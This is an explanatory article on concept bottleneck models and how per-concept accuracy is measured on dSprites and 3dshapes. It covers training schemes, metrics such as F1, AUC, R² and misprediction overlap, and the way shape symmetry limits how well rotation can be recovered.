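# Concept bottleneck models and their accuracy on individual concepts in dSprites, 3dshapes and other synthetic datasets

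## What are concept bottleneck models, dSprites and 3dshapes?

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that makes a prediction about its input in two steps. It first predicts concepts, which are attributes that people can name, such as an object's shape or size, and then computes its final output from those concepts alone. dSprites and 3dshapes are large collections of synthetic images on which researchers often test these models. A program generated each image from known settings, so researchers can compare each predicted concept with its true value.

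One image in dSprites, 64 pixels wide and 64 high, shows a fairly large, somewhat tilted white heart on a black background, up and to the left of the centre. *Now You See Me (CME)* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2020) gives ordinary image classifiers the task of naming the combination of shape and size in such images. With three shapes and six sizes, there are 18 possible answers. An ordinary classifier maps the 4,096 pixels to one of these answers through layers of internal numbers, none of which needs to correspond to anything people have a word for. A concept bottleneck model first converts the pixels into a short list of concepts: heart, scale 0.8, a rotation of about 30 degrees, a horizontal position and a vertical position. The second part of the model receives only this list and combines "heart" and "0.8" into the class for hearts of the fourth size. The list is called a bottleneck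 because the pixels can affect the answer only through it.

The model can't predict the answer using information that the list of concepts omits. If shape were the only concept, the second part of the model would receive "heart" but nothing about size. It could only guess among the six sizes, and would be right one time in six.

### Training the two parts

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name and usual form, but the idea was older. Around 2009, researchers had built systems that recognised faces and animals from named attributes. Networks that predicted answers directly from pixels were soon more accurate. Koh and colleagues showed how to convert such a network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty that pulls each unit towards the true value of its concept.

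Write $x$ for the image, $c$ for the list of its $k$ true concept values and $y$ for the correct final answer. The concept predictor $g$ maps the image to predicted concepts, $\hat{c} = g(x)$. The label predictor $f$ maps those to a predicted answer, so that the whole model computes

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

Training requires all three of $x$, $c$ and $y$ for every example. Once training is over, the model needs only the image.

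A loss function measures the gap between a prediction and the truth, and training adjusts the network until the total loss over the training images is small. Let $L_C$ be the loss on the concepts, summed over all $k$ of them, and $L_Y$ the loss on the final answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining the two. In independent training, $g$ and $f$ never meet until the model is in use, because $f$ learns from the true concepts:

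$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_i L_C(g(x_i), c_i), \qquad \hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y(f(c_i), y_i).$$

Sequential training obtains $\hat{g}$ in the same way, then freezes it and trains $f$ on its predictions, mistakes included:

$$\min_f \; \sum_i L_Y(f(\hat{c}_i), y_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \hat{c}_i = \hat{g}(x_i).$$

Joint training adjusts both parts at once, with a weight $\lambda > 0$ on the concept loss:

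$$\min_{f,\,g} \; \sum_i \left[ \lambda L_C(\hat{c}_i, c_i) + L_Y(f(\hat{c}_i), y_i) \right] \quad \text{with} \quad \hat{c}_i = g(x_i).$$

Suppose that $g$ often mistakes small squares for ellipses. An independently trained $f$ has only received correct shapes, so it treats every predicted "ellipse" as a real one. Under sequential training, $f$ can learn that a small "ellipse" is often a square and make its answer less confident. Joint training can also change $g$ to lower the weighted sum of the losses. A large $\lambda$ favors more accurate concepts, and joint training approaches sequential training as $\lambda$ grows without limit. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the concept loss drops out and the model becomes an ordinary classifier with an unusually sized middle layer. A small $\lambda$ also favors a $g$ whose concept outputs carry useful information that isn't in the concept labels,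 a fault that researchers call leakage.

### What passes through the bottleneck

A "predicted concept" can be a logit, a probability, or a hard 0 or 1. For a yes-or-no concept such as "is a heart", the network first produces a raw score called the logit, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function $\sigma(\ell) = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ converts the logit $\ell$ into a probability between 0 and 1, and a threshold of 0.5 converts the probability into a hard 0 or 1. If two images have logits of 2.2 and 4.4, their probabilities are 0.90 and 0.99, and both get a hard value of 1. A label predictor that takes logits as input can use the difference between the two images on this concept, while one that takes hard values can't.

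Koh and colleagues fed logits to $f$ in their sequential and joint models, but trained the independent $f$ on the true concept labels (zeros and ones). When they fed probabilities to a joint model's $f$ instead, the model's error at naming bird species rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, but correcting its concepts helped more. They attributed the higher error to the sigmoid making training harder.

Yes-or-no outputs suit a concept like "has a red wing" and fit dSprites badly, where shape has three values and rotation has forty. One could split shape into "is a square", "is an ellipse" and "is a heart". Kazhdan and colleagues had already objected in 2020 that nothing then stops a model from declaring one image to be two shapes at once. Say the raw scores are 3 for heart, 1 for ellipse and −1 for square. Three separate sigmoids give probabilities of 0.95, 0.73 and 0.27, so the object is officially a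 heart and an ellipse. The softmax function avoids this by making the values of one concept compete:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{s_v}}{\sum_u e^{s_u}},$$

where $s_v$ is the raw score of value $v$ and the sum runs over all values of that concept. The same three scores now give 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, which add up to 1, and the answer is heart.

Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Disentanglement All You Need?*, built the bottleneck with a separate softmax output and a separate loss for every concept, and fed all the outputs side by side into the label predictor. They found that this worked better than the standard layout on both dSprites and 3dshapes. Counting one unit per value, the five factors that vary in dSprites need 3 + 6 + 40 + 32 + 32 = 113 units and the six in 3dshapes need 57. With a softmax output, a rotation that is wrong by one step out of forty adds as much to the loss as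 one that is wrong by ten, if the model gives the true value the same probability in both cases. A model can instead treat size or angle as a plain number, with a penalty based on how far off the prediction is. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of methods that link concepts to the internals of networks, lists such continuous concepts beside yes-or-no and multi-valued ones.

### What the design promises

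People who build these models hope to get explanations that a person can check, as well as right answers. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma from photographs of skin by first predicting whether the lesion has dots or streaks. A clinician can look for the streaks herself and check that they raise the predicted probability of melanoma, as they should.

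The other hope is that a person can correct the model's concepts before it predicts the class. Suppose the concept predictor labels the heart in our dSprites image an ellipse, and the model predicts the class "ellipse of the fourth size". Someone who sees the image replaces "ellipse" with "heart", leaves the other concepts alone and reruns $f$, which now returns the right class. This correction, called an intervention, takes no retraining, and the person doesn't need to know how the classes are numbered. The replacement is more awkward when the bottleneck contains logits, because a true value of 1 does not correspond to any particular raw score. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the concept's logits over the training data for "present" and the 5th for "absent", and acknowledged that this was ad hoc.

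An intervention changes a number inside the model, not the patient or object it describes. Koh and colleagues give the example of knee swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can still make its arthritis grade more accurate, even though removing the patient's swelling would not cure the arthritis.

Both hopes depend on the concept values being right. If the bottleneck's value for "ellipse" has little to do with whether the image shows an ellipse, the explanation is misleading, and there is no reason to expect that correcting the value will help. The same is true outside image recognition. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that some recent software has a language model answer a fixed set of questions about an input, then uses a hand-written rule to turn the answers into a decision. The questions serve as concepts and the rule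 as a label predictor.

Koh and colleagues tried the design on two real tasks. The first used 36,369 knee X-rays and ten concepts that radiologists had graded, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The model predicted the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The root-mean-square error was 0.418 for the joint and sequential models, 0.435 for the independent one and 0.441 for an ordinary network, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. Replacing just two predicted concepts with the radiologists' values lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. They set the weight $\lambda$ to 1 here. When they lowered it to 0.01 as a control, correcting the concepts made the severity predictions slightly worse.

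The other task was to tell apart 200 species in CUB, a collection of 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The joint model misclassified the species in 19.9% of cases, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network and about 24% for the independent and sequential models. Average concept error was about 3%. When Koh and colleagues instead used a linear classifier to read the concepts from the ordinary network's internal values after training, the error was about 9%. In 2020 this looked like a very good result, because nearly all the named concepts were correct and the joint model was only slightly less accurate than the ordinary network.

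The 3% figure is less impressive than it was taken to be. Each photograph's labels came from a single crowdworker, and Koh and colleagues cleaned them up by taking a majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, every crow was. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the voted labels agree with the original ones on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. They can disagree, for example, when a bird's legs are hidden or when males and females of a species differ. A model that faithfully reported what each photograph shows would therefore score around 82%, and a model can score far higher only by predicting what is typical of the species, whether or not it is visible. Since all images of a species have the same voted labels, recognising the species is enough to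 match every one of them.

CUB's original labels, which crowdworkers gave to each image, are not an easy alternative. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to name the species from these labels, the best reached 37.5% accuracy. It is hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from careless labelling and how much from concepts that don't determine the species, which is largely the problem with this benchmark. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020 and found that 72 used CUB. They judged that all ten of the most common datasets had at least one defect, and that in eight the concepts were partly a matter of opinion.

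### The composition of dSprites and 3dshapes

A program draws each synthetic image from settings called factors, so the labels are known before the image is drawn. Any factor can serve as a concept. The following table lists the factors of both datasets, as described in *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) and *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018).

| Dataset | Factor | Number of values | Values |
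|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Colour | 1 | white |
| dSprites | Shape | 3 | square, ellipse, heart |
| dSprites | Scale | 6 | 0.5 to 1, evenly spaced |
| dSprites | Rotation | 40 | 0 to 2π (a full turn) |
| dSprites | Horizontal position | 32 | 0 to 1 |
| dSprites | Vertical position | 32 | 0 to 1 |
| 3dshapes | Floor hue | 10 | 0 to 1, evenly spaced |
| 3dshapes | Wall hue | 10 | 0 to 1, evenly spaced |
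| 3dshapes | Object hue | 10 | 0 to 1, evenly spaced |
| 3dshapes | Scale | 8 | 0 to 1, evenly spaced |
| 3dshapes | Shape | 4 | coded 0 to 3 |
| 3dshapes | Orientation (viewing angle) | 15 | −30 to 30 degrees, evenly spaced |

Each dataset contains every combination of its factors exactly once, and the images in both are 64 pixels square. dSprites has 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images, in black and white and without added noise. 3dshapes has 10 × 10 × 10 × 8 × 4 × 15 = 480,000 colour images, each a rendered scene with an object standing on a floor in front of a wall. Unlike the dSprites images, these scenes have shadows.

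Researchers at DeepMind made dSprites and 3dshapes to test disentanglement, not concept bottleneck models. Disentanglement means getting a network to separate the factors behind its images without labels. A typical method trains a network to compress each image into about ten numbers and to rebuild the image from them. Researchers hope that one number will track only size, for example, and another only horizontal position. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) argues for learning without labels because labelling takes human time, and the people who do it may be inconsistent or leave out factors that they find hard to identify.

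Checking whether such a method has worked requires knowing the factors. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, created the images that became dSprites so that they could score competing methods against a known truth with no confounding factors. Matthey and colleagues describe the published dataset as a "unit test", a programmer's term for a small check of one piece of software. 3dshapes followed a year later, for Kim and Mnih's experiments. Their test holds one factor fixed while the others vary at random, then finds the internal number that varies least, which should be the one that tracks the fixed factor. This requires a supply of images with any chosen factor fixed, which is why the datasets contain every combination. Their networks found position and scale on dSprites but struggled with rotation and shape; on 3dshapes, they struggled with shape and scale over repeated runs.

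Work on disentanglement still uses the data in this way. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) trains on 3dshapes without labels and uses the true factors only for scoring. A concept bottleneck model uses the same labels as training targets, which avoids a persistent problem in disentanglement, that an unsupervised network may not divide up the images as a person would. According to Schwalbe, disentanglement looks for any independent sources of variation, while the units of a concept bottleneck represent attributes that people already recognise, which need not be independent.

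Synthetic images are better suited than bird photographs to measuring accuracy on individual concepts. Their labels contain no annotator errors, so if a model predicts an ellipse and the label is a heart, the model is wrong. Equally important, the datasets include every combination of concept values. Over the whole dataset, an object's shape therefore gives no information about its position or size, and a concept predictor cannot score well on one concept by recognising another, as it can when wing colour is correlated with species. Each value also appears equally often, so random guessing in dSprites would be right one time in three for shape and one time in forty for rotation.

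Even a correct label can be impossible to recover from the image. For example, a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so its recorded rotation can't be determined from the picture alone.

Another limitation is that the datasets come without a task, so each research group has to choose what its models should predict. In their 2021 comparison, Kazhdan and colleagues used three tasks on dSprites: identifying the shape, deciding whether it is a heart, and deciding whether the object is a heart or one of the three largest sizes, but not both. They also kept only every second position in each direction and every fifth rotation, which left 36,864 images. Such thinning is easy to overlook, but it changes what a score means. With eight rotations instead of forty, a random guess is right one time in eight, and neighbouring angles are much further apart.

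Skirzyński and colleagues think that older synthetic datasets leave too much fixed, so they built two generators that also let researchers set the rule that maps concepts to the answer, the share of wrong labels and how visible each concept is. One draws 7,680 different cartoon robots, which vary in nine body parts. The other draws Sudoku boards with handwritten digits. Its 27 concepts record whether each row, column and block contains every digit exactly once, and a board is valid only if all 27 hold. Unlike the tasks on dSprites, checking a Sudoku board is something people might want to automate.

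## How accurately is each concept predicted, and how is that measured?

Researchers usually report a concept's accuracy, the share of test images on which the model predicts its value correctly. An accuracy of 60% would be poor for a concept with two values, but for rotation in dSprites, which has forty, it would be far above the chance level, the accuracy of guessing without looking at the image.

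If a concept has $v$ equally common values, its chance level is $1/v$, so removing some of the values raises it. For their 2021 comparison, Kazhdan and colleagues removed values from both dSprites and 3dshapes. In 3dshapes, they kept all four shapes but only about half the values of every other factor, which left 14,000 images. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) uses versions in which every concept has only two values. The table gives the chance levels for all of these versions. Where one of two values is more common, the chance level given is the accuracy of a model that always outputs that value.

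| Dataset | Concept | All values | Thinned (2021) | Two values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Shape | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| dSprites | Scale | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| dSprites | Rotation | 2.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| dSprites | Horizontal position | 3% | 6% | 50% |
| dSprites | Vertical position | 3% | 6% | 50% |
| 3dshapes | Floor, wall or object hue (each) | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 3dshapes | Scale | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
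| 3dshapes | Shape | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 3dshapes | Viewing angle | 7% | 14% | 53% |

The last column assumes that every combination of factors appears equally often. The figure for shape in dSprites is 67% because the concept is "square or ellipse", as opposed to heart, and two-thirds of the images fit it. The rotation concept is whether the angle falls in the first or second half of a full turn, and each position concept is which half of the picture the shape is in.

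Splitting a factor's values into two halves also makes the concept easier to predict, beyond raising the chance level. Suppose a model places every dSprites object one step too far to the right. Its accuracy on the 32 horizontal positions is 0%, but its accuracy on "left half or right half" is 97%, because the error changes the answer only at the last position before the middle. A high score on a two-valued concept is therefore weak evidence that the model has found the object's position.

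Another way to get yes-or-no concepts is to make one out of each value, such as "the floor is red". Most of these concepts are false for most images, so a model can have high accuracy without detecting anything. Splitting up dSprites in this way gives 113 concepts, exactly five of which are true of any image. A model that always outputs "no" gets the other 108 right, for an average accuracy of 95.6%. On 3dshapes, which has 57 concepts and six true ones per image, always outputting "no" gives 89.5%.

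Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that separate yes-or-no classifiers tend to be biased towards "no". They trained a concept bottleneck model on artificial points that formed a four-armed spiral, with some arms much more common than others. The model predicted the most common arm too often, especially for nearby points from rare arms, and often assigned a probability close to 1 to several arms at once. Accuracy may not reveal either fault.

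### F1, AUC and R²

Three other measures are in common use, and each of them corrects one weakness of accuracy while having its own.

The F1 score ignores correct "no" answers. Precision $P$ is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of the images with the concept that get a "yes". F1 combines them so that both must be high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

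A model that never outputs "yes" for a concept has a recall of zero and so, by convention, an F1 of zero, however rare the concept is. The sequential model that Koh and colleagues trained on bird photographs had an average concept accuracy of about 97%, but when Kazhdan and colleagues computed its F1 for each concept in 2020, the average was 92%. The gap presumably arises because any one bird lacks most of the 112 attributes, so "no" is usually correct.

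F1 depends on which value of a concept counts as "yes". A model that predicts "square or ellipse" for every dSprites image has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1 on that concept, so its F1 is 0.8. If the concept is defined as "heart" instead, the same predictions give an F1 of 0, because the model never predicts a heart. F1 scores for common and rare concepts therefore aren't comparable, and an average over both is hard to interpret.

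AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids both problems by using the raw scores instead of yes-or-no answers. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 whether the concept is rare or common, and a perfect ranking gives 1. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) uses AUC because accuracy is unsuitable for concepts that rarely occur, and because some of the models it compares learn concepts from similarity scores, which have no natural cut-off between "yes" and "no".

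AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a label predictor may need one. If a model gives every heart a probability of 0.4 and everything else 0.1, its AUC is a perfect 1, yet at the usual threshold of 0.5 it never outputs "heart". AUC can also make a model look more accurate than it is on a very rare concept. If ten of 1,000 images have the concept, and a model ranks twenty of the others above all ten and the rest below, its AUC is still 0.98. But at a threshold just low enough to catch all ten, two out of three "yes" answers are wrong.

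For position, scale and other numerical concepts, a small mistake is better than a large one, and accuracy, F1 and AUC take no account of that. R² does. It compares the squared errors of the predictions $\hat{c}_i$ with those of a model that always outputs the mean $\bar{c}$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (c_i - \hat{c}_i)^2}{\sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})^2}.$$

The model that always predicts one step too far to the right has an accuracy of 0% on horizontal position but an R² of 0.99. For most purposes R² is the fairer measure here, because the predictions are close to the object's true position.

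R² is a bad choice for concepts such as shape and rotation. If square, ellipse and heart are coded 0, 1 and 2, it penalises mistaking a square for a heart four times as heavily as mistaking it for an ellipse, although the order of the codes is arbitrary. R² is even worse for angles, because it treats a prediction of 359 degrees for a true rotation of 1 degree as an error of 358 degrees, when the prediction is only 2 degrees off. A fairer measure would use the shorter distance around the circle.

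Some R² scores also depend on how the information is read out of the network. *DSReg* (2026) reports an R² of about 0.53 for disentanglement models, not concept bottleneck models, on a version of dSprites that limits rotation to a quarter turn. The score is for a linear readout of the factors, so it can be low even when the network encodes them in a form that a linear function can't extract. It is therefore weak evidence of how accurately a model trained on the labels could predict them.

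### What an average hides

Most papers condense the individual scores into one average, which can conceal a concept that the model has barely learned. Suppose that a model trained on dSprites has an accuracy of 99% on shape, scale and both positions, and 55% on rotation. (The figures are invented.) Its average accuracy is

$$\frac{4 \times 99\% + 55\%}{5} = 90.2\%.$$

A model that scores 90.2% on each of the five concepts has the same average as the uneven model. The uneven model is a worse choice for predicting the object's angle, but a better one if only shape and scale matter.

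*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a thesis, describes a concept bottleneck model for scenes from LIBERO-90, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The concepts include whether a cup is present and whether the robot has grasped something. Mean accuracy was 91.9%, and most concepts were above 75%, but some may still be predicted poorly. If an object is missing from three quarters of the scenes, a model could reach 75% accuracy by always predicting that it is absent.

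The same problem affects research on disentanglement, where *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* (2026) warns that scores averaged over all factors are misleading. It finds that a network trained on dSprites without labels captures rotation worst of all the factors. When only scale and rotation varied, only one of the network's internal numbers was active, and it tracked scale, not rotation.

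Accuracies for each concept don't show whether a model's mistakes fall on the same images or different ones. Kazhdan and colleagues illustrated this in 2020 with the task of naming a dSprites object's shape and scale together. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on each concept, so its average concept accuracy is also 90%. On 100 images, it gets ten shapes and ten scales wrong. If both kinds of mistake fall on the same ten images, the other 90 are entirely correct. If they fall on different images, 20 images have a mistake, and a label predictor that needs both concepts can't be more than 80% accurate.

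To tell these cases apart, Kazhdan and colleagues proposed the misprediction-overlap metric, or MPO. It is the share of test images on which at least $m$ concepts are wrong:

$$\text{MPO}(m) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[e_i \ge m],$$

where $n$ is the number of images, $e_i$ is the number of wrong concepts on image $i$, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In the example, MPO(1) and MPO(2) are both 10% when the mistakes coincide. When they don't, MPO(1) is 20% and MPO(2) is zero.

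The two values add up to 20% both times, and this is no accident. With $k$ concepts and an average accuracy of $\bar{a}$,

$$\sum_{m=1}^{k} \text{MPO}(m) = k(1 - \bar{a}),$$

because each side is the average number of wrong concepts per image. The average accuracy thus fixes the total amount of error, and MPO shows whether it is spread thinly over many images or piled up on a few. The distinction matters more as the number of concepts grows. At 97% accuracy on 112 bird attributes, the average photograph has 3.4 wrong concepts. If the mistakes were independent of one another, about 97% of photographs would contain at least one.

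Kazhdan and colleagues computed MPO for the bird photographs. Their own method, CME, reads the concepts from an ordinary classifier's internal values instead of training a bottleneck. Its average F1 was 86.3%, but it got at least four concepts wrong on 25% of the test photographs. The concept bottleneck model did better on MPO but also made mistakes on a significant share of the images.

The metric can leave out concepts that the task doesn't need, which makes a large difference for the two invented models. If only shape and scale count, the uneven model makes a mistake on at most 2% of images, while the even model could make one on nearly 20%. The ranking may reverse when all five concepts count, because the uneven model gets rotation wrong on 45% of images.

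MPO doesn't identify which concepts are wrong, and it counts a rotation that is off by one step the same as one that is off by half a turn. It also doesn't measure how the label predictor uses the concepts. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) rounded every predicted concept to 0 or 1 on the bird photographs. The MPO scores hardly changed, but the standard concept bottleneck model became substantially less accurate at classifying the species.

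### Published results for individual concepts

The main papers on concept bottleneck models don't include a table of accuracy on each factor of dSprites and 3dshapes. Such a table would be useful because an average can hide large differences between concepts. In 2020, Koh and colleagues plotted results for the individual concepts in their X-ray and bird models but tabulated only the average error. Later work has mostly reported the same amount of detail or less.

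The closest thing to such a table is in the 2021 comparison by Kazhdan and colleagues. They trained concept bottleneck models on three tasks for each dataset, using the concept labels of every training image, and measured the accuracy on every factor. These models served as an upper bound for CME, which had only 500 labelled images. The paper shows the results for individual factors only in charts, with no exact figures in the text. These results come from the thinned datasets, so they would not carry over to the full forty rotations.

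Later papers report average accuracy across concepts. An average close to 100% means that every concept is predicted accurately, because no single concept can have more error than all of them combined. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* reports average accuracies of 0.993 on two-valued dSprites and 1.000 on two-valued 3dshapes, from models trained on subsets of roughly 25,000 and 16,000 images. Allowing for rounding, the errors on the five dSprites concepts add up to at most 3.75 percentage points, so each concept is predicted with at least 96% accuracy. By the same argument, accuracy on each of the six 3dshapes concepts is at least 99.7%. Almudévar and colleagues also report 100% on 3dshapes for all their models, though their concepts covered only object hue and scale.

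On 3dshapes, a model can predict coarse concepts almost without error, such as whether a hue is in the lower or upper half of the hues, or which of two pairs a shape belongs to. There is less evidence for fine distinctions, such as those between the fifteen viewing angles. On dSprites, the largest gap in the evidence is rotation with all forty values, for which none of these papers gives a concept bottleneck model's accuracy.

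The lower bound of 96% for two-valued rotation is odd. An ellipse or a square looks the same after half a turn, so a model should only be able to guess which half of the turn it is in. Predicting hearts perfectly and guessing at random for the other two shapes would give 67% accuracy. One possible explanation is the spacing of the angles. The forty values run from 0 to a full turn with both ends included, so half a turn is 19.5 of the 39 steps. An ellipse turned halfway round therefore never lands exactly on another recorded angle, and a network might learn to use the difference of less than five degrees.

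## Why is rotation hard to recover in dSprites?

In dSprites, images that look the same can have different rotation labels. A square looks the same after a 90-degree turn, and an ellipse looks the same after a 180-degree turn. If an image shows a square tilted by 30 degrees, its recorded rotation could equally well be 30, 120, 210 or 300 degrees. No concept predictor can match the rotation label on every square, because it returns the same output for identical images.

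A shape's order of rotational symmetry, $s$, is the number of times it looks the same during a full turn. The order is 4 for a square, 2 for an ellipse and 1 for a heart. *RECON* (2025), a paper on discovering symmetries in data, states that an object's orientation can be determined only up to the set of rotations that leave it unchanged. For a perfect circle, that set includes every rotation, so a picture of a circle contains no information about its angle.

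Researchers in neighbouring fields have run into the same problem. *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* (2022) notes that different factor values can produce the same dSprites image, and keeps only rotations in the first quarter turn, which leaves 184,320 images. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) instead gives all equivalent rotations of a square the same label.

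### The highest possible scores

Suppose the rotations are spread evenly around the circle and a model predicts shape, scale and position perfectly. The image then narrows the rotation down to $s$ equally likely angles, spaced $360/s$ degrees apart. The model will pick the right one $1/s$ of the time, so its accuracy on rotation can't exceed 25% for squares, 50% for ellipses and 100% for hearts. The three shapes are equally common, so the maximum for the whole dataset is the mean of these, 58%.

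For ellipses, R² on rotation can be at most 0.25, because an ellipse looks the same after a 180-degree turn. Each image therefore fits two angles, 180 degrees apart. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is their mean, which is 90 degrees from both, so the squared error is always $90^2 = 8{,}100$. Angles spread evenly from 0 to 360 degrees have a variance of $360^2/12 = 10{,}800$, which makes the highest possible R² $1 - 8{,}100/10{,}800 = 0.25$.

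The same calculation works for any order of symmetry. The variance of $s$ points spaced $2\pi/s$ apart is $(2\pi/s)^2(s^2-1)/12$, and therefore

$$R^2_{\max} = 1 - \frac{(2\pi/s)^2\,(s^2-1)/12}{(2\pi)^2/12} = 1 - \frac{s^2-1}{s^2} = \frac{1}{s^2}.$$

For a square this is 1/16, or about 6%.

The same ambiguity limits accuracy to 67% on the two-valued concept of whether the rotation is in the first or second half of a full turn. A square looks the same at four angles, two in each half, and an ellipse looks the same at two angles, one in each half, so a model can only guess the half for these shapes.

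| Shape | Order of symmetry | Highest accuracy | Highest R² | Highest accuracy, first or second half-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 4 | 25% | 6% | 50% |
| Ellipse | 2 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Heart | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All three | | 58% | 44% | 67% |

Because of these ceilings, a model that predicts the other four dSprites concepts perfectly and does as well as possible on rotation has an average concept accuracy of only 91.7%. Someone who didn't know about the symmetry might spend a long time trying to improve that average.

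No single set of predictions achieves both the highest possible accuracy and the highest possible R². For an ellipse, a model that always returns one of the two angles that match the image has an accuracy of 50%, the best possible, but half of its predictions are off by 180 degrees. Its mean squared error is 16,200 and its R² is −0.5, which is worse than a model that outputs 180 degrees for every image.

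The ceilings also depend on how often each rotation occurs. *A Generative Model of Symmetry Transformations* (2024) resamples dSprites so that squares still have rotations from the full turn, while ellipses have rotations only between 0 and 90 degrees. An ellipse's angle is then recoverable, because the other angle that would produce the same picture never occurs, but a square's is as ambiguous as before. Thinning out the rotations evenly doesn't help. In the thinned dataset that Kazhdan and colleagues used, each picture of a square still matches four of the eight remaining angles, to within a few degrees.

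### What training does with ambiguous labels

During training, a network receives near-identical pictures of ellipses, half of them labelled 30 degrees and half 210. The loss function determines what the network learns to output for them.

When the angle is treated as a plain number and trained with squared error, the loss pushes the output towards the mean of the labels, here 120 degrees. An ellipse at 120 degrees lies at right angles to the one in the picture. For a square tilted by 30 degrees, the mean of the four labels is 165 degrees, which is equivalent to turning the square in the picture by 45 degrees. In both cases the network converges on the angle at which the shape would look least like the image. These predictions achieve the highest possible R² on squares and ellipses, even though they are visibly wrong.

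*Symmetry-Robust 3D Orientation Estimation* (Scarvelis, Benhaim and Zhang, 2025) proves a similar result for three-dimensional objects, whose orientation is a rotation matrix instead of a single angle. If an object has a rotational symmetry, the solution that minimises squared error is the average of its equivalent orientations, adjusted to make it a valid rotation. In the paper's example, a bench looks the same after half a turn about its vertical axis. Averaging its two orientations cancels out all information about which way it faces, so every rotation about that axis is an equally good solution. Something similar happens in two dimensions if a network outputs the angle as an arrow on a circle, because the two arrows for an ellipse point in opposite directions and add up to zero.

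Cross-entropy, the usual loss for a softmax output, gives a more useful result. Let $p_1, \dots, p_s$ be the probabilities that the network assigns to the $s$ equivalent angles. Each is the recorded one equally often, so the average loss is

$$-\frac{1}{s}\sum_{j=1}^{s} \log p_j,$$

which is smallest when every $p_j$ equals $1/s$. The network learns to give an ellipse's two angles a probability of 0.5 each and a square's four angles 0.25 each. Scarvelis and colleagues prove this too, for a classifier that chooses among 24 rotations of a three-dimensional object. The smallest possible loss is $\log s$, or 0.69 for ellipses and 1.39 for squares, and further training can't reduce it.

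An ellipse looks the same at 30 and 210 degrees, so a prediction that splits the probability between those angles describes the image accurately. Reporting only the most probable angle loses this information. Because the two probabilities are almost equal, a trivial difference between two images can change the reported angle by half a turn.

The same pattern appears when a network is trained without labels. In *Unsupervised Object Representation Learning using Translation and Rotation Group Equivariant VAE*, Nasiri and Bepler (2022) trained a network to separate an object's rotation and position from its appearance. Their plot of estimated against true rotations on dSprites clearly showed the symmetries of the three shapes. Approximate symmetry also caused errors. On handwritten digits, some estimates for 0, 1 and 8, which look much the same upside down, were wrong by about half a turn. With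 their most accurate network, the typical error on these three digits was 17 or 18 degrees, compared with about 3 degrees for 6 and 9.

### The spacing of the recorded angles

The ceilings above assume that the four matching orientations of a square look identical. In dSprites they differ slightly, because the forty recorded angles include both 0 and 360 degrees. Nasiri and Bepler describe the angles as linearly spaced, so each step is $360/39 = 9.23$ degrees and a quarter turn is 9.75 steps. If the forty angles had stopped one step short of 360 degrees, each step would have been exactly 9 degrees and a quarter turn exactly ten steps.

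The rotation values include both 0 and 360 degrees, so the first and last rotations are the same for hearts as well as squares. Each rotation has 18,432 images, so the dataset should contain 18,432 pairs of identical pictures whose labels are a full turn apart. Matthey and colleagues wrote that they chose the values so that all pixel outputs would differ, but that can't be true of these pairs unless rounding in the drawing program changed a pixel or two.

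The other look-alikes differ slightly from one another. A quarter turn is 9.75 steps, but angles are recorded only at whole steps, so the closest match to a square at 0 degrees is at 92.3 degrees, where the square looks tilted by 2.3 degrees. For an ellipse at 0 degrees, the closest matches are at 175.4 and 184.6 degrees, where it looks tilted by 4.6 degrees. Apart from the repeated end, no two recorded rotations give a square or an ellipse exactly the same tilt.

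A model that could measure tilt perfectly would therefore recover every rotation except the first and last, which it could only guess between. Its accuracy would be 97.5% for all three shapes, far above the 58% ceiling. Its R² would be only 86%, because the best prediction for the repeated pictures, which make up one image in twenty, is 180 degrees, and this is wrong by 180 degrees every time.

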